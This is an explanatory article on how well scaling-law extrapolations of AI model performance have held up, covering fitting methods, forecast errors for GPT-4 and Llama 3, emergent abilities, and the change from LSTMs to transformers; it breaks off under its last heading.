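# How well scaling-law extrapolations have survived changes in AI architecture and training method

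## What a scaling law predicts and how an extrapolation can fail

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements of trained AI models, that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict the performance of a model trained with hundreds or thousands of times more compute. Hestness and colleagues fitted such curves across several kinds of task in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) made them the usual way to plan the training of large language models. Legal thresholds set in training compute and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive now also rely on the idea that more compute predictably improves performance.

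*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as regularities measured within one controlled family of experiments, useful only while the architecture, data mixture, optimizer and evaluation stay comparable from run to run. The recipe is everything that stays fixed while the models grow, from the architecture to the training procedure. AI developers change their recipes constantly, so a forecast that extends several years ahead usually spans a change of recipe.

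### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured on text kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven.

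Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a dense transformer, the standard design that uses every parameter to process every token, takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

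The simplest scaling law ties loss to compute alone:

L(C) = E + kC^(-a)

E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Part of it comes from the unpredictability of text, since no amount of training reveals which name a novelist will pick for a minor character. The rest of the formula, kC^(-a), is the reducible loss. The constant k sets its height, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope -a.

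Exponents for language models are small. With a = 0.05, ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, and halving that loss takes about a million times more compute. A small error in a predicted loss therefore corresponds to a large error in the compute needed to reach it.

Developers who want to choose model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) separately use the form L(N, D) = E + AN^(-α) + BD^(-β). E is the floor on the loss, AN^(-α) is the penalty for a model that is too small, and BD^(-β) is the penalty for too little data.

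### Fitting the curve and testing it

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the usual procedure for fitting a scaling law. A team fixes a recipe, trains models at several scales, measures the loss of each, and searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measurements. The standard search, from Hoffmann and colleagues, compares the logarithms of predicted and observed loss using the Huber loss, an error measure that limits the influence of outlying runs. It starts from a grid of 4,500 initial guesses for the five constants, adjusts each guess until the fit stops improving, and keeps the best result. The data often consist of only a few dozen runs.

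A scaling law's close match to the runs used to fit it is weak evidence that it will predict larger ones. A stronger test is to leave the largest runs out of the fit and compare the law's predictions with their actual results. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argued that scaling laws should be judged by this test and criticized earlier work for generally reporting the best-fitting constants instead. That practice has continued. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) tabulates how published scaling laws were made and marks several of them as never validated.

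*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is a recent test of extrapolation in robotics. It trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict how a scene will change when a robot acts. A law fitted at smaller scale predicted the quality of models at much larger scale. The formula lets the slope change as compute grows, so the line can curve on logarithmic axes.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast more uncertain in proportion to the logarithm of its distance from the small runs, and that having to estimate the floor adds further uncertainty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) traces how an error in one measured loss affects the prediction. Suppose the floor is known, and a team has five runs, evenly spaced on a log scale, that span a factor of ten in compute. With an ordinary straight-line fit, a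 1% error in the reducible loss of the largest run becomes a 3% error in the forecast at a thousand times that run's compute. At an exponent of 0.05, a 3% difference in reducible loss corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute. An unlucky random seed or a badly tuned learning rate can produce the original 1% error.

### Why a good fit can predict badly

The floor, E, is the easiest term to get wrong because no one ever observes it. Suppose a recipe has E = 1.7, a reducible loss of 1.0 at some compute C0, and an exponent of 0.05. A straight line fitted to the total loss on log-log axes, with no floor, gives an exponent of about 0.019. Within a factor of ten on either side of C0, that line stays within 0.2% of the true loss, so the fit looks excellent. At a million times C0, it predicts a loss of 2.09, but the true loss is 2.20, and the recipe would need roughly another 150 times more compute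 to reach 2.09. Overestimating the floor causes the opposite error, a forecast that progress is about to stall.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit can easily make the exponent less than half what it should be. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues compared power laws with and without an irreducible loss term on held-out points for five language models, with the amount of training data as the input. The errors were about 10 to 22 times as large without the term.

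Including a floor on the loss does not settle which curve is right. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four real sets of training runs and looked for curves that matched them at least as well as the one the standard search returned. They then extrapolated these curves to 300 times the largest training compute. Between the most optimistic and the most pessimistic curve, the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of that spread arises because the standard search stops too early, which left its fits with errors 2% to 180% above the lowest attainable. But a better search does not remove the problem, since two curves within 1% of the best possible fit to a synthetic set of runs still differed by a factor of about 75. These are extremes, and one additional run at a larger scale would probably rule out many of the curves that the existing data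 cannot distinguish.

The two-term formula above may also have the wrong form, because it assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. According to *Skaling* (2026), from Meta's research group FAIR, that assumption produces systematic errors when data is scarce or training runs far longer than usual. Adding one exponent that couples the two inputs cut the average percentage error by a factor of 1.5 to 3, both within the fitted range and on larger held-out runs.

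Caballero, Gupta and colleagues went further and let the exponent change along the way. Their "broken" law joins several power laws smoothly end to end. With one break, and x for whatever quantity is growing, it reads:

y = E + kx^(-a) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-gf)

Here y is any measure of performance, d is the scale at which the break occurs, g is the change in the exponent, and f sets how gradual the change is. The extra factor is close to 1 far below d, which leaves the ordinary power law, and the exponent becomes a + g far above d. Among five candidate formulas, the broken law extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks in a public benchmark. The ordinary power law with a floor was best on 4% and 5%, respectively. A formula with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for the broken law, and the extrapolation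 results on held-out data are stronger evidence.

The formula still cannot predict performance beyond a sharp break from runs that stop well short of it. The 2022 paper tested a small transformer on adding four-digit numbers. Performance improved slowly until the training set reached about 415 examples, and then much faster. To predict the later part of the curve, the fit needed runs with up to 720 examples, well past the break. Even in a simulation with all random noise removed, it needed runs with up to 415. This is because, under the formula, the loss at half the scale of a sharp break (f = 0.1, g = 1) differs from an unbroken power law by about one part in 10,000 of the reducible loss, which is too little to detect in real data.

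Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the approach to several inputs that vary at once, including parameters, data, training steps, inference steps and settings such as the learning rate. The unified law gave the best extrapolation on 61% of the vision tasks and 89% of the language tasks. Three of its competitors were simplified versions that can, in principle, approximate the same set of curves, so its advantage comes from its built-in restrictions rather than extra flexibility. Some of the fitted runs must still lie close to each break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that a single curve, even a flexible one, leaves out uncertainty that the forecaster ought to report.

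### What a new recipe can do to the curve

All of these errors can occur while the recipe stays the same. When developers change the recipe, the old curve may still be accurate for the old recipe but a poor guide to what they will achieve with the new one. If the new recipe scales predictably at all, four outcomes are possible, and a single change can produce more than one of them.

The mildest failure is a shift by a constant factor. The exponent stays the same, the coefficient k falls, and the new recipe needs the same fraction of the old recipe's compute at every loss. Researchers usually measure this gain with the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe needs to match the new one. Because exponents are small, modest reductions in loss give large multipliers. At an exponent of 0.05, a recipe that lowers the reducible loss by 10% is worth about eight times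 the compute. A forecaster who learns of such a shift can move the old curve along the compute axis and keep using it.

Forecasting is harder when the exponent changes, because the multiplier then depends on scale. This would happen, for example, if two recipes had equal reducible loss at compute C0, but the old one had an exponent of 0.05 and the new one had an exponent of 0.06.

| Compute given to both recipes | How much lower the new recipe's reducible loss is | Compute multiplier |
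|---|---|---|
| C0 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 × C0 | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 × C0 | 6.7% | 4 |
| 1,000,000 × C0 | 13% | 16 |

The multiplier is the compute ratio raised to the power 0.06/0.05 - 1, or 0.2. At a ratio of a million, the old recipe needs about 16 times as much compute to match the new one. The difference is hard to notice near C0. With the floor of 1.7 and reducible loss of 1.0 from the earlier example, the two recipes' total losses stay within 1% of each other from a tenth of C0 to ten times C0. Below C0 the new recipe is slightly worse, so a team that compared the two only there could easily discard the one that does better at larger scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues remark that the methods that do best at small scale often lose their lead at large scale, and a difference in exponent can cause this. Detecting such a difference takes runs of both recipes across a wide range of compute,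 whereas one good comparison is enough to measure a constant shift.

A new recipe can also change which input matters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. If 10 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters are active, using the total as N in 6ND overstates its training compute tenfold. A law fitted to dense models also gives no basis for choosing which of the two counts to use when predicting loss. Models that reason at length before they answer raise the same difficulty with compute, because the quality of their answers depends partly on compute used after training, which a curve of performance against training compute leaves out.

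Finally, the loss may keep falling exactly as predicted but stop tracking the ability people care about. Zhao notes that a benchmark with a pass mark can jump suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and that a benchmark can saturate while the loss is still improving. If a task requires 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. The robot models have a similar threshold. Their prediction error fell smoothly with compute and was a good guide to planning success overall, but only models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP could solve the simulated tasks that involved handling objects.

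Not every recipe scales predictably. Zholus and colleagues build their models on top of a separate, frozen network that turns images into numbers. Performance scaled predictably with one version of that network but not with the preceding version.

### Scaling laws and time trends

Many charts of AI progress plot scores against release dates. These time trends don't isolate the effect of scale, because budgets grow, recipes improve and data changes over the same period. In a scaling-law experiment, researchers hold the recipe fixed and vary the scale.

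Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better recipes improve models as much as another threefold increase would. Models then improve as if compute on the old recipe had grown twelvefold a year. Someone who attributes all of this improvement to compute will overestimate the effect of compute and expect progress to stop if budgets stop growing, even though better recipes would still add the equivalent of threefold growth a year. Someone who extrapolates the old scaling law using only compute growth will underestimate progress. The trend over time might also stay steady through several changes of recipe, each of which made some fitted scaling law useless. A steady trend therefore doesn't prove that any particular scaling law held, and progress hasn't necessarily slowed when a scaling law fails.

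To judge a past extrapolation, we need to know what was fitted (which measure of performance, against which input, for which recipe), over what range of scale, how far beyond that range the fit was extended, and what was observed once models of that size existed. It is easy to overlook how far a fit was extended, because a straight line on logarithmic axes looks equally convincing at four times the fitted range and at a million times.

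## Predictions within one recipe: GPT-4, Llama 3 and the step from loss to task scores

A scaling law is most likely to hold when the large model differs from the small ones only in scale. OpenAI and Meta have published forecasts under these conditions, for GPT-4 in 2023 and Llama 3 405B in 2024. Both companies extrapolated across at least a thousandfold increase in compute and reported that the results closely matched the forecasts, but neither published the size of its error.

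### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of the model's loss and programming ability. OpenAI measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, which it trained with the same method and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was close to the prediction.

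Programming ability was the harder target. HumanEval is a set of Python problems with automatic tests, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate, over a group of problems, roughly followed a power law in compute:

-mean[log(pass rate)] = kC^(-a)

The left side behaves like a loss for whole programs. A value of 2 corresponds to a geometric mean pass rate of 14%, a value of 1 to 37%, and a value of 0 to 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. The fits used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main error was in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did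 worse than predicted.

The selection of problems made the prediction easier. Pass rates near zero are almost impossible to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore left out abilities that the small models lacked altogether, which are the ones a safety team would most want to foresee.

OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remained hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome. The task came from a contest to find cases where larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen with scale among earlier models, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI reports no registered forecast for this task, but extending the existing trend would have predicted the wrong direction.

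### Meta's two-step forecast for Llama 3 405B

Meta wanted to predict benchmark accuracy for a model with a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that existing scaling laws usually predicted only loss, and that laws fitted to small runs can be noisy. Meta therefore split the forecast into two parts.

For Llama 3, Meta first trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Using the compute-optimal model at each budget, it fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the text of the correct answer. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to accuracy. Together, the two fits predict a score from a compute budget.

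Meta shows the result for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions, and says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score. Meta describes the extrapolation as covering four orders of magnitude, but the factor is 3,800 when measured from the largest of the small runs.

The second step used models from more than one recipe. To fit the S-curve, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small runs but with a different data mix and a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. These models gave the fit some points at higher accuracy, so the second step extrapolated less far than the first. The successful prediction is good evidence that compute predicted the loss on correct answers, but weaker evidence that small runs alone could have predicted the score, and it covers only one benchmark.

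Meta also used the same small runs to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Extrapolating from them gave an estimated optimum of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters. Testing that estimate directly would have required training models of other sizes with the same full compute budget.

### The usual size of the error

Companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts in their launch reports, so a broader sample is a better guide. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected training records for 485 published models from more than 40 families and estimated over 1,000 scaling laws from them. For each family, they fitted a law to all but the largest models, then compared the loss it predicted for the largest models with their actual loss.

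The best error Choshen and colleagues typically obtained was about 4%. Assuming that the large model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18%. No curve could eliminate some of the remaining error, because training the same model again from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to about 4%. Choshen and colleagues argue that even a 20% error can be tolerable when a team is choosing between options that differ a lot.

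A 4% error in total loss is large for forecasting. With the previous section's floor of 1.7, reducible loss of 1.0 and exponent of 0.05, it is about 11% of the reducible loss, which corresponds to a factor of eight to ten in compute. OpenAI's chart appears to show a much smaller error, but it is hard to say how small without a printed number.

Predictions improved when the fit used more small models, and Choshen and colleagues suggest five as a safe minimum. Using the losses recorded during each run, instead of only the final ones, also helped, except for those from the start of training. For OPT, a family of models from Meta, and Pythia, a public family built for research, errors exceeded 15% when the fit used all the data and fell to between 4% and 10% when it left out the first 10 billion tokens.

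Extra constants in the formula are less reliably useful than the floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to five small Pythia models and predicted the larger ones' loss on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Adding a floor cut the average error from 22% to 6%, but going from three constants to five improved the fit to the small models and worsened the predictions for the large ones.

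Much of the literature gives too little detail for anyone to check errors like these. *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which stated a quantitative law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released their scores or trained models. Only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and *(Mis)Fitting* judged that most did not meaningfully validate their law. It also found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely cover.

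### Why task scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss is averaged over millions of tokens, each of which contributes a little information, while a benchmark may have a few hundred questions, each marked only right or wrong. On a test of 100 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, which can be more than the real difference between two neighboring small runs.

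Pass-or-fail scoring adds a second difficulty because it can turn steady gains into a sudden rise in scores, as in the earlier example of a task with 100 steps.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for an additional reason, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models place on wrong answers. Suppose that more training raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4% and that of one wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The loss on the correct answer improves, but the model now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

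### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that, by this definition, an ability is emergent when extending the trend from small models would not have predicted it.

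Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the choice of metric. If the metric requires an exact match, a model gets no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored the same outputs with a metric that gives partial credit, many jumps became smooth curves.

That explains some cases but not all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and in a model's internal representations during a single training run. Zhao recommends taking a claim of emergence seriously only after trying a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty and varying the prompts. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast had used two of these methods, predicting the logarithm of the pass rate and grouping problems by difficulty.

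The dispute matters less for forecasting than it may seem. Even if the jump is an artifact of exact-match scoring, anyone who needs to know when a model will start getting complete answers right still has to predict the exact-match score, and small models that all score zero provide no trend to extrapolate.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way around the zeros. They give each model a controlled amount of help, for instance the opening part of a worked solution, or a solution with some of its words hidden. With enough help, even small models score above zero. Accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the model's scale, so one S-shaped curve can describe the two together:

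accuracy = L + (A - L) × σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃)

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, σ is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1, and L and A are the lowest and highest accuracy the curve can reach. The full version also has a minimum score, below which the curve stays flat. Once the constants are known, setting H to zero forecasts accuracy on the original, unaided test.

They tried this on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, with the Delphi series of models. Unaided, these models score near zero until about 10^22 FLOP, which would look like an emergent ability. The hinted law, fitted to runs of at most 10^20 FLOP, predicted the 25.9% score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary law fitted to the same runs predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the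 error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the hinted law reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

So at least one apparent jump could be predicted from models far below the scale at which it appeared. The method needs a correct solution to each problem, so it cannot yet be applied to problems that nobody has solved. The best GSM8K forecast used a different form of help, in which a stronger model with the solution in its prompt influenced each word of the answer.

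### How often laws for task scores hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of over-trained models by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped only at larger scales, were too noisy to interpret, or showed no trend.

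Whether task scores followed a clear trend depended on details of the setup. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and then fell for one group's models but improved steadily for another's. Both groups had trained on the same collection of web text, but they used different architectures and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in one group's models but not in the other's, because the latter's losses covered too narrow a range.

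The 39% figure measures how often one simple kind of curve fits well, not how far forecasts miss. A task that follows an S-curve counts as a failure of the law, even though a forecaster with data from the steep part might predict the rest.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured how far their predictions missed. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. After correcting accuracy for guessing, they fitted its negative logarithm directly to compute, without predicting loss first. Their formula is nearly the one OpenAI used for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms.

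Fits to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP predicted the scores of larger models with an average error of 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the first step that the second step magnifies.

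These results are compatible with the 39% figure. The Apple team studied 12 popular benchmarks under one modern recipe and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, which removes many of the flat and noisy stretches that Lourie and colleagues counted as failures. The largest held-out models also had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run, so an error of 2 points there is weak evidence of how large the error would be at 3,800 times.

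Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs to forecast how scores will develop, instead of choosing a formula. The network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, together with the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens, and predicts the accuracies for the remaining 80%. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve from loss to accuracy, even though Hu and colleagues supplied the S-curve with the true future loss. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the outcome 77.6% of the time.

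The network helps once a run is under way and extrapolates at most fivefold in compute, but OpenAI and Meta needed a different kind of prediction.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Forecast | Compute of the target relative to the largest fitted run | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code (OpenAI) | At least 10,000 times | Close; no figure |
| GPT-4, HumanEval groups (OpenAI) | At least 1,000 times | Mostly close; too high on the easiest group; no figure |
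| Llama 3 405B, ARC Challenge (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3,800 times | Slightly too low; no figure |
| Delphi, GSM8K with hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |
| Delphi, GSM8K without hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | 13 points too low |
| 12 benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points off on average |
| 66 tasks, later part of a run (Hu and colleagues) | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points off on average |

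The success of these forecasts depended on whether the small models produced a usable signal, not just on how far the forecasts extrapolated. The two GSM8K forecasts differed in this respect, though they used the same models and covered the same thousandfold gap. OpenAI got a usable signal by leaving out problems that some models never solved, and Meta got one by measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of the score.

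The training data also has to stay fixed. When the Apple team trained on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, general question answering still improved predictably, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. Loss is also a less reliable guide to task scores when the data changes. Lourie and colleagues used a test of conversational question answering to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another text collection. The RedPajama models did better when the comparison was at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better when it was at equal loss on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments* held the training data constant and found that two versions of the transformer with the same loss had similar task scores. Models with the same loss can still end up with different task scores after later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

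Careful tuning matters most for small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, models of 4 to 34 million parameters showed no scaling law when the team tried only four combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With 256 combinations, an accurate law appeared, and it held for models up to 268 million parameters. Good settings are rarer in small models: 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tunes every size equally lightly will therefore tend to underestimate its small models and fit a curve that is too steep. Even with good tuning, curves fitted to separate samples of 128 runs per size agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the loss floor.

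Borrowing a law from another model family is much riskier than fitting a new one. Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from one family and applied them to others. In the open OLMo family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from records of 1-billion-parameter models. For OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, the errors were 15% to 37%, depending on the size of the models in the fit. When Hu and colleagues predicted task scores, their comparison formulas made errors about four times as large on Pythia and on a model that mixes transformer and recurrent layers as on new runs of the families used for fitting.

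## From LSTMs to transformers: when a new architecture changes the slope

Applying an old scaling law to a new architecture is an extreme case of borrowing a law from another model family, because at first nobody has large runs of the new design to check it against. The biggest change of architecture in language modeling began in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, which started to replace the LSTM. Early experiments suggested that a new architecture lowers the curve without changing its exponent. Later experiments showed that transformers also improve faster with scale, so a forecast based on LSTMs would have become less accurate as budgets rose.

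An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, which has to hold anything it will need later. Learned gates control what the network erases from that memory, what it adds and what it passes on. A transformer keeps a record of every token in its context, the stretch of text it can process at once, and uses attention to draw directly on any of them. The computation required for attention grows with the square of the context length, while an LSTM's computation grows only in proportion to it.

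### The case for a fixed exponent

Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how error fell as the training set grew, using the best model size they could find for each amount of data (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). For language, they compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, another design that reads text in order. The training sets ranged from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection. Error fell with an exponent of about 0.066 for all three designs, to within 1%, although the four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer ones.

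Other comparisons gave the same result. Two quite different speech recognition systems had the same exponent, 0.299, and changing the optimizer lowered the error of character-level language models by about 5% but barely changed the slope. "We have yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent," the team wrote. They concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and then scale up the best one, because every design would improve at the same rate.

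The experiments covered a narrower set of designs than that advice requires. Every language model was recurrent, meaning it passed a memory from token to token, and none was a transformer. The exponents also describe improvement with data, not compute. The results are good evidence that recurrent designs scale similarly over a 400-fold range of data, but they provide little evidence about the effect of replacing recurrence with attention.

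### Where LSTMs fall behind

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of the context but worse on later ones. The LSTM's fixed-size memory would explain this, since it becomes a handicap only when there is a lot to remember. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger transformers gained more from each additional stretch of context, which is a reason to expect the gap to widen with scale. They did not fit a compute exponent for LSTMs.

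*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared LSTMs and transformers on speech. Droppo and Elibol, at Amazon, trained both architectures on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next few slices of sound. For each architecture, the best loss at each compute budget followed a power law with a floor, and the same floor fit both. The exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving the loss above the floor took about 64 times as much compute with LSTMs and 34 times as much with transformers. By the formula in the first section, the transformer's compute multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.5 for every tenfold increase in compute.

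At small sizes the LSTMs were better, so the 2017 advice would have led a team to the wrong design for large models.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, looked for the same effect across ten architectures, most of them transformer variants, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that rankings changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant discovered by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest size its loss was higher (1.55 against 1.49), even though it used more compute per input. Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute. Its loss fell only from 2.23 to 2.16 between 224 million and 739 million parameters, while the standard transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61 over nearly the same range.

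Tay and colleagues summarized each architecture by the slope of a straight line fitted to its results. The standard transformer had the steepest slope against compute, at 0.54, compared with 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.25 for Performer. The fits had no term for irreducible loss, so these slopes are not exponents of reducible loss. The slopes are also less reliable than the changes in ranking. Most lines were fitted to only four or five model sizes, and every architecture was trained with the same number of steps, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, which may have suited some designs better than others.

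Architecture also affected how much a lower loss improved performance on tasks. Funnel Transformer, which shortens the input as it passes through the layers, had a reasonably competitive loss but scored much worse on language-understanding tests after fine-tuning.

### Measuring the gap on text

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the compute exponents of LSTMs and transformers on text. In the latest version, the researchers trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and one-layer LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million on web text from C4. They subtracted a fixed loss floor of 1.9 for both architectures and fitted power laws to the best losses from 10^16 FLOP upward. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

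They also built a "retro" transformer by reversing four refinements made since 2017, including changes to how the model normalizes its internal signals and tracks word order. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's. In these experiments, the move from recurrence to attention changed the slope, while the later refinements mostly lowered the curve. Replacing AdamW, the usual optimizer, with an older method also left the slope nearly unchanged.

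With exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, the multiplier grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues read the multiplier off the curves at two loss levels, then extended the curves to historical compute budgets.

| Improvement over the LSTM | Compute multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer, at a total loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | Fitted curves, in or near the measured range |
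| Modern transformer, at a total loss of 4.4 | 29 | Fitted curves, in or near the measured range |
| Transformer, at 2017 compute levels | 77 | Extrapolation |
| Early transformer sized by Kaplan's rule, at a 2023 budget | 352 | Extrapolation |
| All improvements counted, at a 2023 budget | 3,360 | Extrapolation plus an estimate from other studies |

The 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000. The total gain of 3,360× is the product of three gains: 352× from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7× from a better split between parameters and data, and 2.6× from improvements that the team treated as equally useful at every scale, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. On a logarithmic scale, the change of architecture makes up 72% of the total.

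On the fitted curves, an LSTM trained with the 2023 budget would reach a loss of about 3.2, and a modern transformer would reach about 2.7. A forecaster who had extended the LSTM curve to that budget would have overestimated the reducible loss by around 70%, even with correct values for the budget and the irreducible loss.

Together, the smaller refinements helped less than their separate effects would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer one at a time, and most changes were worth less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the gains from the four retro components predicted a combined factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern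 car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. A forecaster who multiplies the gains reported for individual inventions will probably count some of the progress twice.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

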